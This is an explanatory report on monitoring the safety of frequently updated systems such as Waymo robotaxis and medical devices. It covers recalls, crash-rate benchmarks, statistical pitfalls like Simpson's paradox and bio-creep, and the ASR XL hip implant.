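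The apparent bleeding risk of the blood thinner dabigatran changed with the method used to measure it. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, the standard older drug. Doctors expect bleeding with warfarin and seldom report it. In Sentinel's pilot data, new users of dabigatran had 1.6 stomach and bowel bleeds per 100,000 days of treatment, against 3.5 for new users of warfarin. That comparison was also crude, because the two groups of patients differed. A later study of about 134,000 older patients adjusted for the differences and found fewer brain haemorrhages with dabigatran but 28% more major stomach and bowel bleeding.

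When existing records are not enough to answer a question, the FDA can order the company to do a new study. These studies often run late. Of 614 studies that companies took on in 2009 and 2010, about a fifth had not started five or six years later. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that about a third of the 104 had a trial past its original completion date. For a driving company with monthly releases, a study finished three years late would cover software that had since been updated 36 times.

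The European Union's 2017 device law requires makers to plan how they will keep gathering clinical data throughout a product's life, or justify not doing so, and to use the data to update the evaluation that supports the product's certificate. Makers of higher-risk devices must also summarise the safety evidence at least once a year. These duties suit a changing product better than a single study does, because they continue when the product changes. The weakness is that the maker designs the follow-up and interprets the results.

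### Watching medical AI for falling performance

Medical AI can get worse without any update, because patients and hospitals change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the arrival of Covid patients had caused many false alarms. Across 24 American hospitals using the same product, daily alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%.

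Staff can easily see a jump in alerts, but checking whether the software still identifies the right patients is harder, because they must compare its output with diagnoses that may come days later or that treatment may have prevented. In the meantime, engineers can monitor the inputs. If patients begin to differ from those in the training data, the software may be getting less accurate, but it may also still work well.

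Incident databases are little help in finding harms. In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined MAUDE reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging their safety. The system depends on someone noticing that a particular device failed in a particular case. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it may never learn that there was anything to report.

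In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources people use, what should trigger a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. The request created no new duties, and the comment period closed on 1 December. Later that week, the FDA separately announced a pilot called TEMPO for certain digital health devices for chronic conditions. Companies in the pilot can offer a device before meeting some of the usual requirements if they collect and report data on how it performs.

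Waymo owns its robotaxis and can search their logs itself, whereas a maker of hospital software usually has to ask each hospital for records. Outsiders have much less data about either system.

### Crash reports, investigations and recalls

The main American reporting duty for automated driving is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 and last substantially amended in June 2025. It applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash. The company has five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report minor crashes monthly if the damage exceeds a threshold. When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

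These crash reports are more reliable than voluntary reports from doctors, because the cars' own sensors usually record an impact and companies face penalties for failing to report. The order does not require companies to report mileage, however, so the reports alone do not give a crash rate. Companies have also been able to keep the software version confidential, so outsiders cannot compare releases.

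The order also leaves out dangerous mistakes that do not end in a crash. A device maker has to report a malfunction that could seriously injure someone if it happened again, but the order does not require a robotaxi company to report that it found its cars driving past stopped school buses if the cars hit nothing.

NHTSA can still investigate, sometimes on very little evidence. In October 2025 it opened an investigation after one Waymo car drove around a school bus that was letting children off. Since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. It then asked Waymo for its records.

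NHTSA could take a more systematic approach, borrowed from Sentinel, and send every robotaxi operator the same query, such as how many times its cars met a school bus with its stop arm out and how many times they drove past. The companies would run the query on their own logs and return two numbers for each release. NHTSA could then calculate a rate without handling any video, although it would need to audit some logs to check the companies' counts.

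A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA and recall them. For a robotaxi fleet, this usually means sending out new software. The filing can come long after the repair. Waymo submitted its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* in May 2025, but the report concerns software from before the company's release of 7 November 2024. Anyone using recall dates to judge when a fleet had a fault could therefore be wrong by six months.

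### Indicators tied to the safety case

A developer can also look for faults by checking the assumptions in its own safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for automated vehicles, describes safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator links a claim in the safety case to something the developer can count and a threshold the count should not cross. If the count crosses the threshold, the claim is false or its evidence is inadequate, even if nobody has been hurt.

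The safety case might claim that the car stays out of closed freeway lanes. The developer could count how often cars approach a closed lane and how often they enter one, and set a threshold of one entry per 10,000 approaches. Entries will be rare, so the developer could also count late swerves out of a closing lane. A rise in late swerves could give a warning before any car enters a closed lane.

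Some of the assumptions in a safety case are about people. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A safety case that relies on remote assistants needs an indicator of how often they answer wrongly. The developer could measure this by having a second person review a sample of the answers.

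Indicators are limited because someone has to think of the claim that each one tests. Developers will probably choose indicators for hazards they already know about. Reports from passengers, police and the public are still useful because they can reveal a fault that no indicator covers.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo recalled its cars twice in 2026 for driving into closed freeway lanes. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes the earlier events. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April, five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled closures.

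On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

The cars began receiving new software on 16 June. The update was meant to help them recognise construction zones, give those zones higher priority, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

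Waymo cars kept entering closed lanes. The company's November filing lists eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. A video of the encounter spread widely (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

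It is unclear how Waymo first learned of most of these events. Its 2 July filing on the spring events gives the dates its committees met, but not who or what alerted them. Police officers were involved in the Interstate 280 incident, so people outside the company knew about it.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after concluding that earlier corrections had not worked. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Several days later, Waymo stopped freeway service everywhere, which affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company filed the new recall on 19 November, this time for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. It was still working on the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls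 Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. They can still use ordinary streets, and Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo took a similar measure in the spring, after finding that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, a fault it reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a fix, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy. Restricting the operating domain is a sensible first response because it reduces the danger at once, even before engineers understand the cause.

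The events came in clusters, with five cars in one day, then seven, then three. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars running the same release tend to make the same mistake at the same place until someone intervenes. A company therefore needs to block a stretch of road for the whole fleet within minutes of the first entry. The number of closures the software misread is also a better guide to how common the fault is than the number of entries, because seven entries at one site are not seven independent failures.

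To resume driving on California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not published a numerical threshold. If it wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 3,000 separate closures without entering any, by the same formula that gives RAND's 275 million miles. Cars with specialists on board could encounter some of these, and simulation could add variations. Planned closures are easier to handle because road authorities can announce them in advance, but a rolling police roadblock won't be on any map.

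### Revalidating the fix

A fix is itself a new release, and it can fail to solve the problem or create another. Waymo's recall over school buses shows how both can happen. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an improvement in how the software predicted what other road users would do. The change came in the release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out.

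On 22 September, field monitoring detected the first known event. In October, engineers analysing a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. After validation, which the filing does not describe, the cars received the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

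Waymo made these fixes fairly quickly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered them sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

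The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were ten incidents a month for two months and then four a month for the next eight months of school, 32 of the 52 would come after a fix that had cut the rate by 60%. The fleet was also growing. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA marked the total as confidential, and Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

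The later incidents may also have different causes. The January event in Austin happened because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, which no correction to the software's priorities would have prevented. Waymo had corrected one reason a car might pass a school bus, but parents and regulators wanted the cars to stop passing school buses at all. A company should state beforehand whether its fix has to remove one cause of a behavior or stop the behavior entirely.

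Ordinary recall paperwork doesn't show whether a remedy worked. American vehicle makers report how many of the recalled vehicles have received the remedy. That number is informative when owners have to visit a dealer, but a robotaxi fleet can reach 100% in two weeks whether or not the remedy works. The requirement for medical device makers is more useful, because they must review whether a corrective action was effective and verify that it did not make the device less safe in some other way.

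A review of the school-bus fix for side effects would start with the feature that caused the trouble. A car that is more likely to stay stopped for a school bus might also be more likely to block an ambulance, so engineers would need to test both. The June freeway fix has a similar risk. If the software gives more weight to cones, it may give too little to a stalled lorry.

To judge whether the fix works, the company could set a target per encounter. Suppose the faulty release drove past 1 in 500 stopped school buses and the company promises fewer than 1 in 5,000. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, it would need about 15,000 encounters without driving past a bus. A fleet that met 500 stopped school buses a day would need 30 school days, so the company should not announce success in the first week. This is still far more practical than waiting for injuries. A month without incidents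 in July is not evidence that the fix works, because schools are closed.

The company can't rely on citations for this count. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record passing vehicles, and a district without them would probably catch fewer violations. If the fleet expanded mainly into such districts, citations per mile would fall even if the driving didn't improve. The cars' own recordings are a better source, if someone checks them against the buses' recordings where both exist.

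Human drivers also commit this offence. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do this before it decided on the recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers may be fair when judging the service as a whole, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place, because a single correction can reach every car in the fleet.

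### Why the crash rate showed nothing

Waymo's cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and the 11 entries into closed freeway lanes hardly affect that figure. At five million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 29 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November and, at its usual rate, had about 19 injury crashes. The 11 entries added none. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of injuring someone, they would have added about one injury crash on average, while chance alone commonly moves the total by four or five in either direction.

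The system can therefore have a low crash rate and still repeat this fault in freeway work zones. Cars seldom encounter these zones, so the fault has little effect on an average over all driving, but a road worker behind the cones is exposed to it whenever one of the cars approaches. A crash there could also be severe, because cars travel fast on freeways and people in a work zone have little protection.

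Monitoring crashes more closely, for instance with a sequential test, would not have revealed the entries, because there were no crashes to count. The crash reports required by the Standing General Order would not have included them for the same reason. A disproportionality table might have revealed them, but only if the company had included events without a collision.

The best tool for this fault is a safety performance indicator that counts entries into closed lanes per closure approached, separately for each release. With a threshold of one entry per 10,000 approaches, 11 entries would have been acceptable only if the fleet had approached at least 110,000 closed lanes in those 40 days. Waymo could also have used the indicator to test the June fix before October. Regulators would need the same count, because without it the DMV has to wait for construction crews and police officers to report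 what the cars did.

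## Comparing crash rates while software, roads and benchmarks change

Crash rates are the best public evidence on whether robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, although they did not reveal the closed-lane fault, because nobody was hurt. Waymo's record is the most useful because the company publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors do not. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes with a serious or fatal injury is 95% lower than the human benchmark.

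### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

*Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, sets out the method Waymo's researchers use. They start with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where the cars drive, keep only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the vehicle rate is the fair comparison.

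NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so the researchers divide the recorded injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They don't correct the rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city.

The researchers then adjust for where the cars drive, using a method from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). They divide each area into cells of about half a square mile and average the cells' human crash rates, weighting each cell by the miles robotaxis drove there. Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more often. When Waymo introduced this weighting in October 2024, the injury benchmark rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles.

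Waymo's advantage shrinks without these corrections but doesn't disappear. Removing the under-reporting correction would lower today's benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56. If the location weighting still adds 29%, removing that too would lower the benchmark to about 2.0, and Waymo's crash rate would be 66% below it instead of 82%. Insurance data avoid the police-reporting problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

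Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. It also leaves out freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since provided freeway benchmarks, but Waymo's comparison doesn't yet use them. This gap is important because 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided relative to the benchmark were collisions between vehicles at intersections. Freeways have no ordinary intersections, so Waymo's cars may not have the same advantage there.

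Researchers from universities, insurers, developers and independent institutes have agreed on good practice for comparing crash rates in the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which is now the basis for work on an international standard. Under it, researchers should match the kinds of crash, the driving conditions and the units on both sides of the comparison. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adds that researchers should publish the benchmark and fix the reporting period before they see any results. Otherwise, a company with plenty of data can wait to report until some comparison looks favourable.

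Definitions can also change partway through a record. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report every crash with under $1,000 of damage, so Waymo dropped the comparison with human drivers that included crashes of every severity. The year before, it had started counting injuries of unknown severity, which added several older crashes to its total.

### What chance allows

The published reductions imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 that human drivers would have had at the benchmark rate. The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, and the upper end is 79% below the benchmark.

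The totals imply only three serious crashes, against 58 expected. The interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large reduction, but the count may be incomplete. Waymo classes a crash as serious only when a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. The intervals are also calculated as if the benchmark were exact, so they leave out any error in the corrections.

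### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. The institute used Waymo's mileage but chose the crashes itself. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with the reports that self-driving companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or no real crash had happened.

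The researchers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% qualified, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 76%.

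For injury crashes the institute found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The results by city agree less well:

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's reduction | IIHS's reduction, police-reportable crashes |
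|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |

The Austin result is based on very little driving, but the San Francisco result is harder to explain. The institute included crashes that only damaged property. According to Waymo's release notes, Californian police records miss many of these, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. But the same underreporting affects Los Angeles, which still shows a 71% reduction, so it can't be the whole explanation.

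Critics have focused on the data. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, stressed that robotaxi crash data are much harder to sort through than human crash data. The sorting involves judgement. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar written test to the reports and classed 26.8% as reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the count would go from 64 to 79 and the reduction would fall to 61%. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that reading every description by hand can't continue as fleets grow.

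Jang's most interesting criticism is that robotaxis often drive without a passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In the more serious driverless crashes that Jang analysed, someone was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger aboard and 14% of those without, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. Jang attributes about 42% of this gap in severity between driverless and human-driven cars to the empty cars. As a rough estimate, if Waymo's empty cars had injured people in as large a share of crashes as its occupied ones, its injury-crash rate would rise by just over half, to about 1.05 per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 72%.

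Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an inflated airbag fell by 82% too. This is good evidence that most of the reduction is real. Removing the driver also spares a person from injury, even though it isn't better driving. But a company comparing two releases has to track occupancy. If its cars drive empty more often after an update, the injury rate may fall for that reason alone.

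A software update can also change how often self-driving cars are towed without changing how severe their crashes are. In Jang's full set of crashes, the self-driving vehicle was the only one towed in 791 cases, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159, although self-driving cars are more often the ones hit. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. A release that was better at resuming after a scrape would therefore reduce tows, and anyone who used towing as a sign of severity would wrongly conclude that crashes had become milder.

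### What the total hides about the latest release

One of Waymo's arguments for pooling its releases is that recent miles make up most of the total, because the fleet has grown so quickly. Another is that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for finding out whether a technology reduces crashes in general, but it gives little protection against a bad update. Suppose a new release doubled the injury-crash rate and drove 20 million miles, about a month's driving, before the company replaced it. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72, and the published reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

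Outsiders can learn slightly more by subtracting one edition of the record from the next. At the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, also a reduction of 82%, which implies about 119 crashes. The first half of 2026 therefore added roughly 64 crashes in 100 million miles, or 0.64 per million, compared with 0.70 before. Chance would allow a rate between 0.49 and 0.81, so this doesn't show an improvement, though it makes a large deterioration unlikely. The implied number of serious crashes stayed at three, when human drivers would have had about 20 more. (The later edition also includes Atlanta, which the earlier comparison left out.)

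Half a year still covers several releases. The downloadable files give each crash's date and place, but the September 2025 field list has no entry for software version, and the mileage file gives only a running total for each place.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) described its results as consistent even though it had expanded into airports and new areas. A steady average is reassuring about the service as a whole, but it can hide changes that cancel each other out.

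### How the average can improve while the driving gets worse

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in a busy city and a quiet one, and moves most of its cars to the quiet city just as it introduces a new release:

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Busy city | 40 crashes in 40 million miles (1.0 per million) | 12 crashes in 10 million miles (1.2 per million) |
| Quiet city | 4 crashes in 10 million miles (0.4 per million) | 20 crashes in 40 million miles (0.5 per million) |
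| Both cities | 44 crashes in 50 million miles (0.88 per million) | 32 crashes in 50 million miles (0.64 per million) |

The new release has a 20% higher crash rate in the busy city and a 25% higher one in the quiet city, yet its overall rate is 27% lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the new release did most of its driving where crashes are rare.

Comparing each release with a location-weighted human benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because location affects robotaxi and human crash rates differently. The human benchmark in San Francisco is 3.4 times the one in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate in San Francisco is only 1.2 times its rate in Phoenix.

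A fleet with Waymo's actual crash rates that drove half its miles in Los Angeles and half in San Francisco would have 83% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. If it shifted to 20% of its miles in Los Angeles and 80% in San Francisco, the reduction would rise to 88% with the same software. If a new release then crashed 20% more often in both cities, the reduction would still be about 86%, so the company could announce an improvement on the original 83%.

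### Separating one release from another

To compare crash rates across updates, the company should record the software version for every mile as well as every crash, since each version's rate is its crashes divided by its miles. It should also record the map version, the road type, the time of day, the weather and whether anyone was aboard. Publishing a table of miles and crashes for each release, city and type of road would be enough for most purposes, and would avoid the privacy problems of publishing each car's movements.

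With those labels, analysts can stratify by comparing the releases within each city and then combining the results. In the example, at the old release's crash rates, the new release's miles would have produced 10 × 1.0 + 40 × 0.4 = 26 crashes. The new release had 32, or 23% more, so the paradox disappears. But stratifying makes the comparison less precise. Of the 26 expected crashes, 16 come from the quiet city, where the old release's rate is based on only four crashes, and a difference of six is well within chance. Dividing the data further by weather and time of day would leave many groups with no crashes.

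Another remedy is to give recent miles more weight. An analyst might halve the weight of each mile, and of each crash, for every 13 weeks that have passed. For a fleet driving a steady five million miles a week, the last four weeks would then carry 19% of the weight. If this month's release doubled the crash rate, the weighted average would rise by 19%, barely more than the 17% by which chance commonly moves it. If the weight halved every four weeks instead, the same release would raise the average by 50%, but chance would commonly move it by about 32%.

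Weighting by date is crude because it treats a corrected speed limit the same as a completely retrained network. Analysts could instead discount the old miles according to how much the software changed, but they would have to judge the size of that change beforehand.

A hierarchical model uses the data to inform that judgement. It assumes that each release has its own crash rate and these rates cluster around a common average. If the rates of earlier releases differed a lot, the model bases its estimate for the new release mostly on that release's own record. If they were nearly identical, it pulls the estimate strongly towards the average. Insurers have long used a similar approach, called credibility weighting, to price policies for customers with short claims histories. The 2026 pricing paper applies it to self-driving cars whose operating domain changes.

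Suppose the true rates of past releases varied by about 20% around 0.67. In a common version of the model, this is equivalent to starting every new release with 25 crashes in 37.3 million miles already on its record. A release then has 27 crashes in its first 20 million miles, about twice the usual number. Its own rate is 1.35, but the model's estimate is

(25 + 27) / (37.3 + 20) = 0.91 crashes per million miles

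If past releases had varied by 50%, the starting record would be only 4 crashes in 6 million miles, and the estimate would be 1.19.

The company must therefore know how much injury crash rates really differ between releases. With about 13 injury crashes per monthly release, chance alone makes the observed rates vary by 27%, so detecting an additional true variation of 20% would take around 30 releases. Counting more frequent events, such as minor contacts, would give a quicker answer, but releases may differ more or less in minor contacts than in injuries.

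The same model can include cities. The estimate for a release that has hardly driven in Atlanta then draws on that release's results in Phoenix and on earlier releases' results in Atlanta. This helps with ordinary variation but is risky when a fault appears in only one place, because the other data will tend to hold down the estimated crash rate after the first few crashes there. The model also assumes that the new release is similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful after a change of network design or sensors. The release's raw counts should therefore be reported with the estimate, so that reviewers can see how much the model has changed the result.

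### Patients from an earlier period

Drug researchers face the same problem in platform trials, which test several treatments against one shared control group and add or drop treatments as they go. If a drug joins in the third year, researchers can also compare it with control patients from the first two years, called non-concurrent controls. Including these patients would enlarge the control group, but they may have been treated under different conditions.

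RECOVERY, a British platform trial of Covid treatments, shows how badly a comparison with an earlier control group can mislead. In the spring of 2020, about 26% of the control patients in its test of the steroid dexamethasone died within 28 days. The trial showed that dexamethasone saved lives, and hospitals adopted it at once. When the researchers later tested aspirin, 17% of patients died both in the group that received it and in that test's own control group, so aspirin made no difference to survival. If the researchers had used the spring controls instead, aspirin would have seemed to prevent a third of deaths. Better care and a different mix of patients explained the whole difference between the two control groups.

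In draft guidance from December 2023, the FDA recommended comparing a drug mainly with control patients who joined the trial during the same period and could have been assigned to that drug. For a fleet, the equivalent controls are cars running the old release in the same weeks, ideally with releases assigned to cars at random. If only the new release may drive on freeways, its freeway miles have no eligible controls and don't belong in the comparison.

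The FDA also advises researchers to account for changes in the share of patients who receive each treatment, and a staged release changes that share deliberately. For example, suppose two equally safe releases each have 1.0 crash per million miles in a wet month and 0.5 in the dry month that follows. The fleet drives the same distance each month, and the company puts the new release on 10% of its cars in the wet month and 90% in the dry one. Over the two months, the new release has 0.55 crashes per million miles and the old one 0.95, so the new one looks 42% safer. Comparing the releases separately for each month removes this false difference.

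Researchers sometimes keep control patients from earlier in a trial. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, used a statistical model with a term for each two-week period to estimate how outcomes changed over time. Such a model can use earlier patients properly if changes over time affected every treatment group in the same way. It works best when at least one treatment was given in both the earlier and later periods, which links them.

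A release that stays in service for a while can link an older release to a newer one. Suppose release B crashed 10% less often than A when both ran in spring, and C crashed 5% more often than B when both ran in summer. The estimate for C against A is 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, or about 5% fewer crashes, although A and C never ran in the same season. But with 33 injury crashes for each release in each comparison, the true ratio could be about twice or half the estimate. The link also fails if the change of season affects the releases differently, for example if summer brings more cyclists and only one release handles them badly.

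The human benchmark can also be a non-concurrent control. Waymo's September 2025 files compare its driving since September 2020 with human driving in 2022. American road deaths per mile fell by about 10% between 2022 and 2024. If injury crashes fell as much, an 82% reduction relative to human drivers would shrink only to about 80%, which hardly matters when comparing robotaxis with people. But a 10% drift is half of a 20% non-inferiority margin. A company that compared each release with an old human benchmark could therefore easily mistake a change in human driving for a change in its software.

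## Preventing a slow decline over many approved updates

Even a well-matched comparison of crash rates will miss a very small change, and a company that updates its software often can make many small changes in a year. Suppose it releases an update every two weeks, and each may have a crash rate 2% higher than the one before. After 26 updates, the crash rate could be 67% higher than the original (1.02²⁶ ≈ 1.67), even though every update passed.

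The rate would rise from Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles to 1.12. This is still 70% below the company's human benchmark, so a comparison with human drivers would not reveal a problem. Comparing each release with its predecessor wouldn't help either, because ruling out a 2% increase would take about 40,000 injury crashes, or 60 billion miles of driving, for each release.

Any practical test has a margin wide enough for small declines to pass easily. A test with a 20% margin that passes an equally safe release 80% of the time will pass one that is 2% worse about 70% of the time. It will pass a release that is 20% worse only 2.5% of the time, so the main danger is a long series of small declines.

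Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing the non-inferiority margin at least partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo. The size of the margin may not be enough protection, since *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concludes that it does not prevent this decline.

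Poorly run comparisons make the problem worse. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. This happens because the two groups become more alike. The same could happen in a fleet if some cars assigned to the new release miss the overnight update and keep running the old one.

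### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The FDA's 510(k) route produces long chains of comparison. A new device is compared with an earlier one, which may itself have reached the market through comparison with a still earlier one, and so on back to products already on sale when the law changed in 1976. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine review requested by the FDA, found that nobody had systematically assessed those original devices for safety or effectiveness.

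The best-known failure is DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. Two months after the clearance, Australia's register of joint replacements reported that patients with this hip often needed repeat surgery. In 2010 the register for England and Wales reported a repeat-surgery rate of about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

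The FDA had classed these hips as high-risk, which normally means they need premarket approval. But device types that predated the 1976 law could use the 510(k) route until the agency ordered otherwise. It did not do so for metal-on-metal hips until 2016, in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval*. No metal-on-metal total hip replacement now has FDA approval.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) explains that the ASR XL combined three features that its maker had matched to different earlier devices, and that nobody had tested the combination in patients. The problem was therefore more than 95 small losses adding up. Laboratory tests had also missed some of the risk. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that failed hips of this type, from several makers, had worn more than the tests before clearance predicted.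 A driving release could have the same weakness if it combined a network tested on city streets, freeway functions tested with an older network, and a new camera tested with neither network.

The 510(k) route has a reasonable defence. It handles most of the devices the FDA reviews, many of which change little from one model to the next. Lefkovich and Rothenberg say laboratory testing effectively contains small-scale creep in most cases. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis and did not suggest the cleared devices were unsafe. It thought long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them. However, it found too little evidence to be sure and recommended replacing the route. According to MedCity News, the FDA never accepted that advice.

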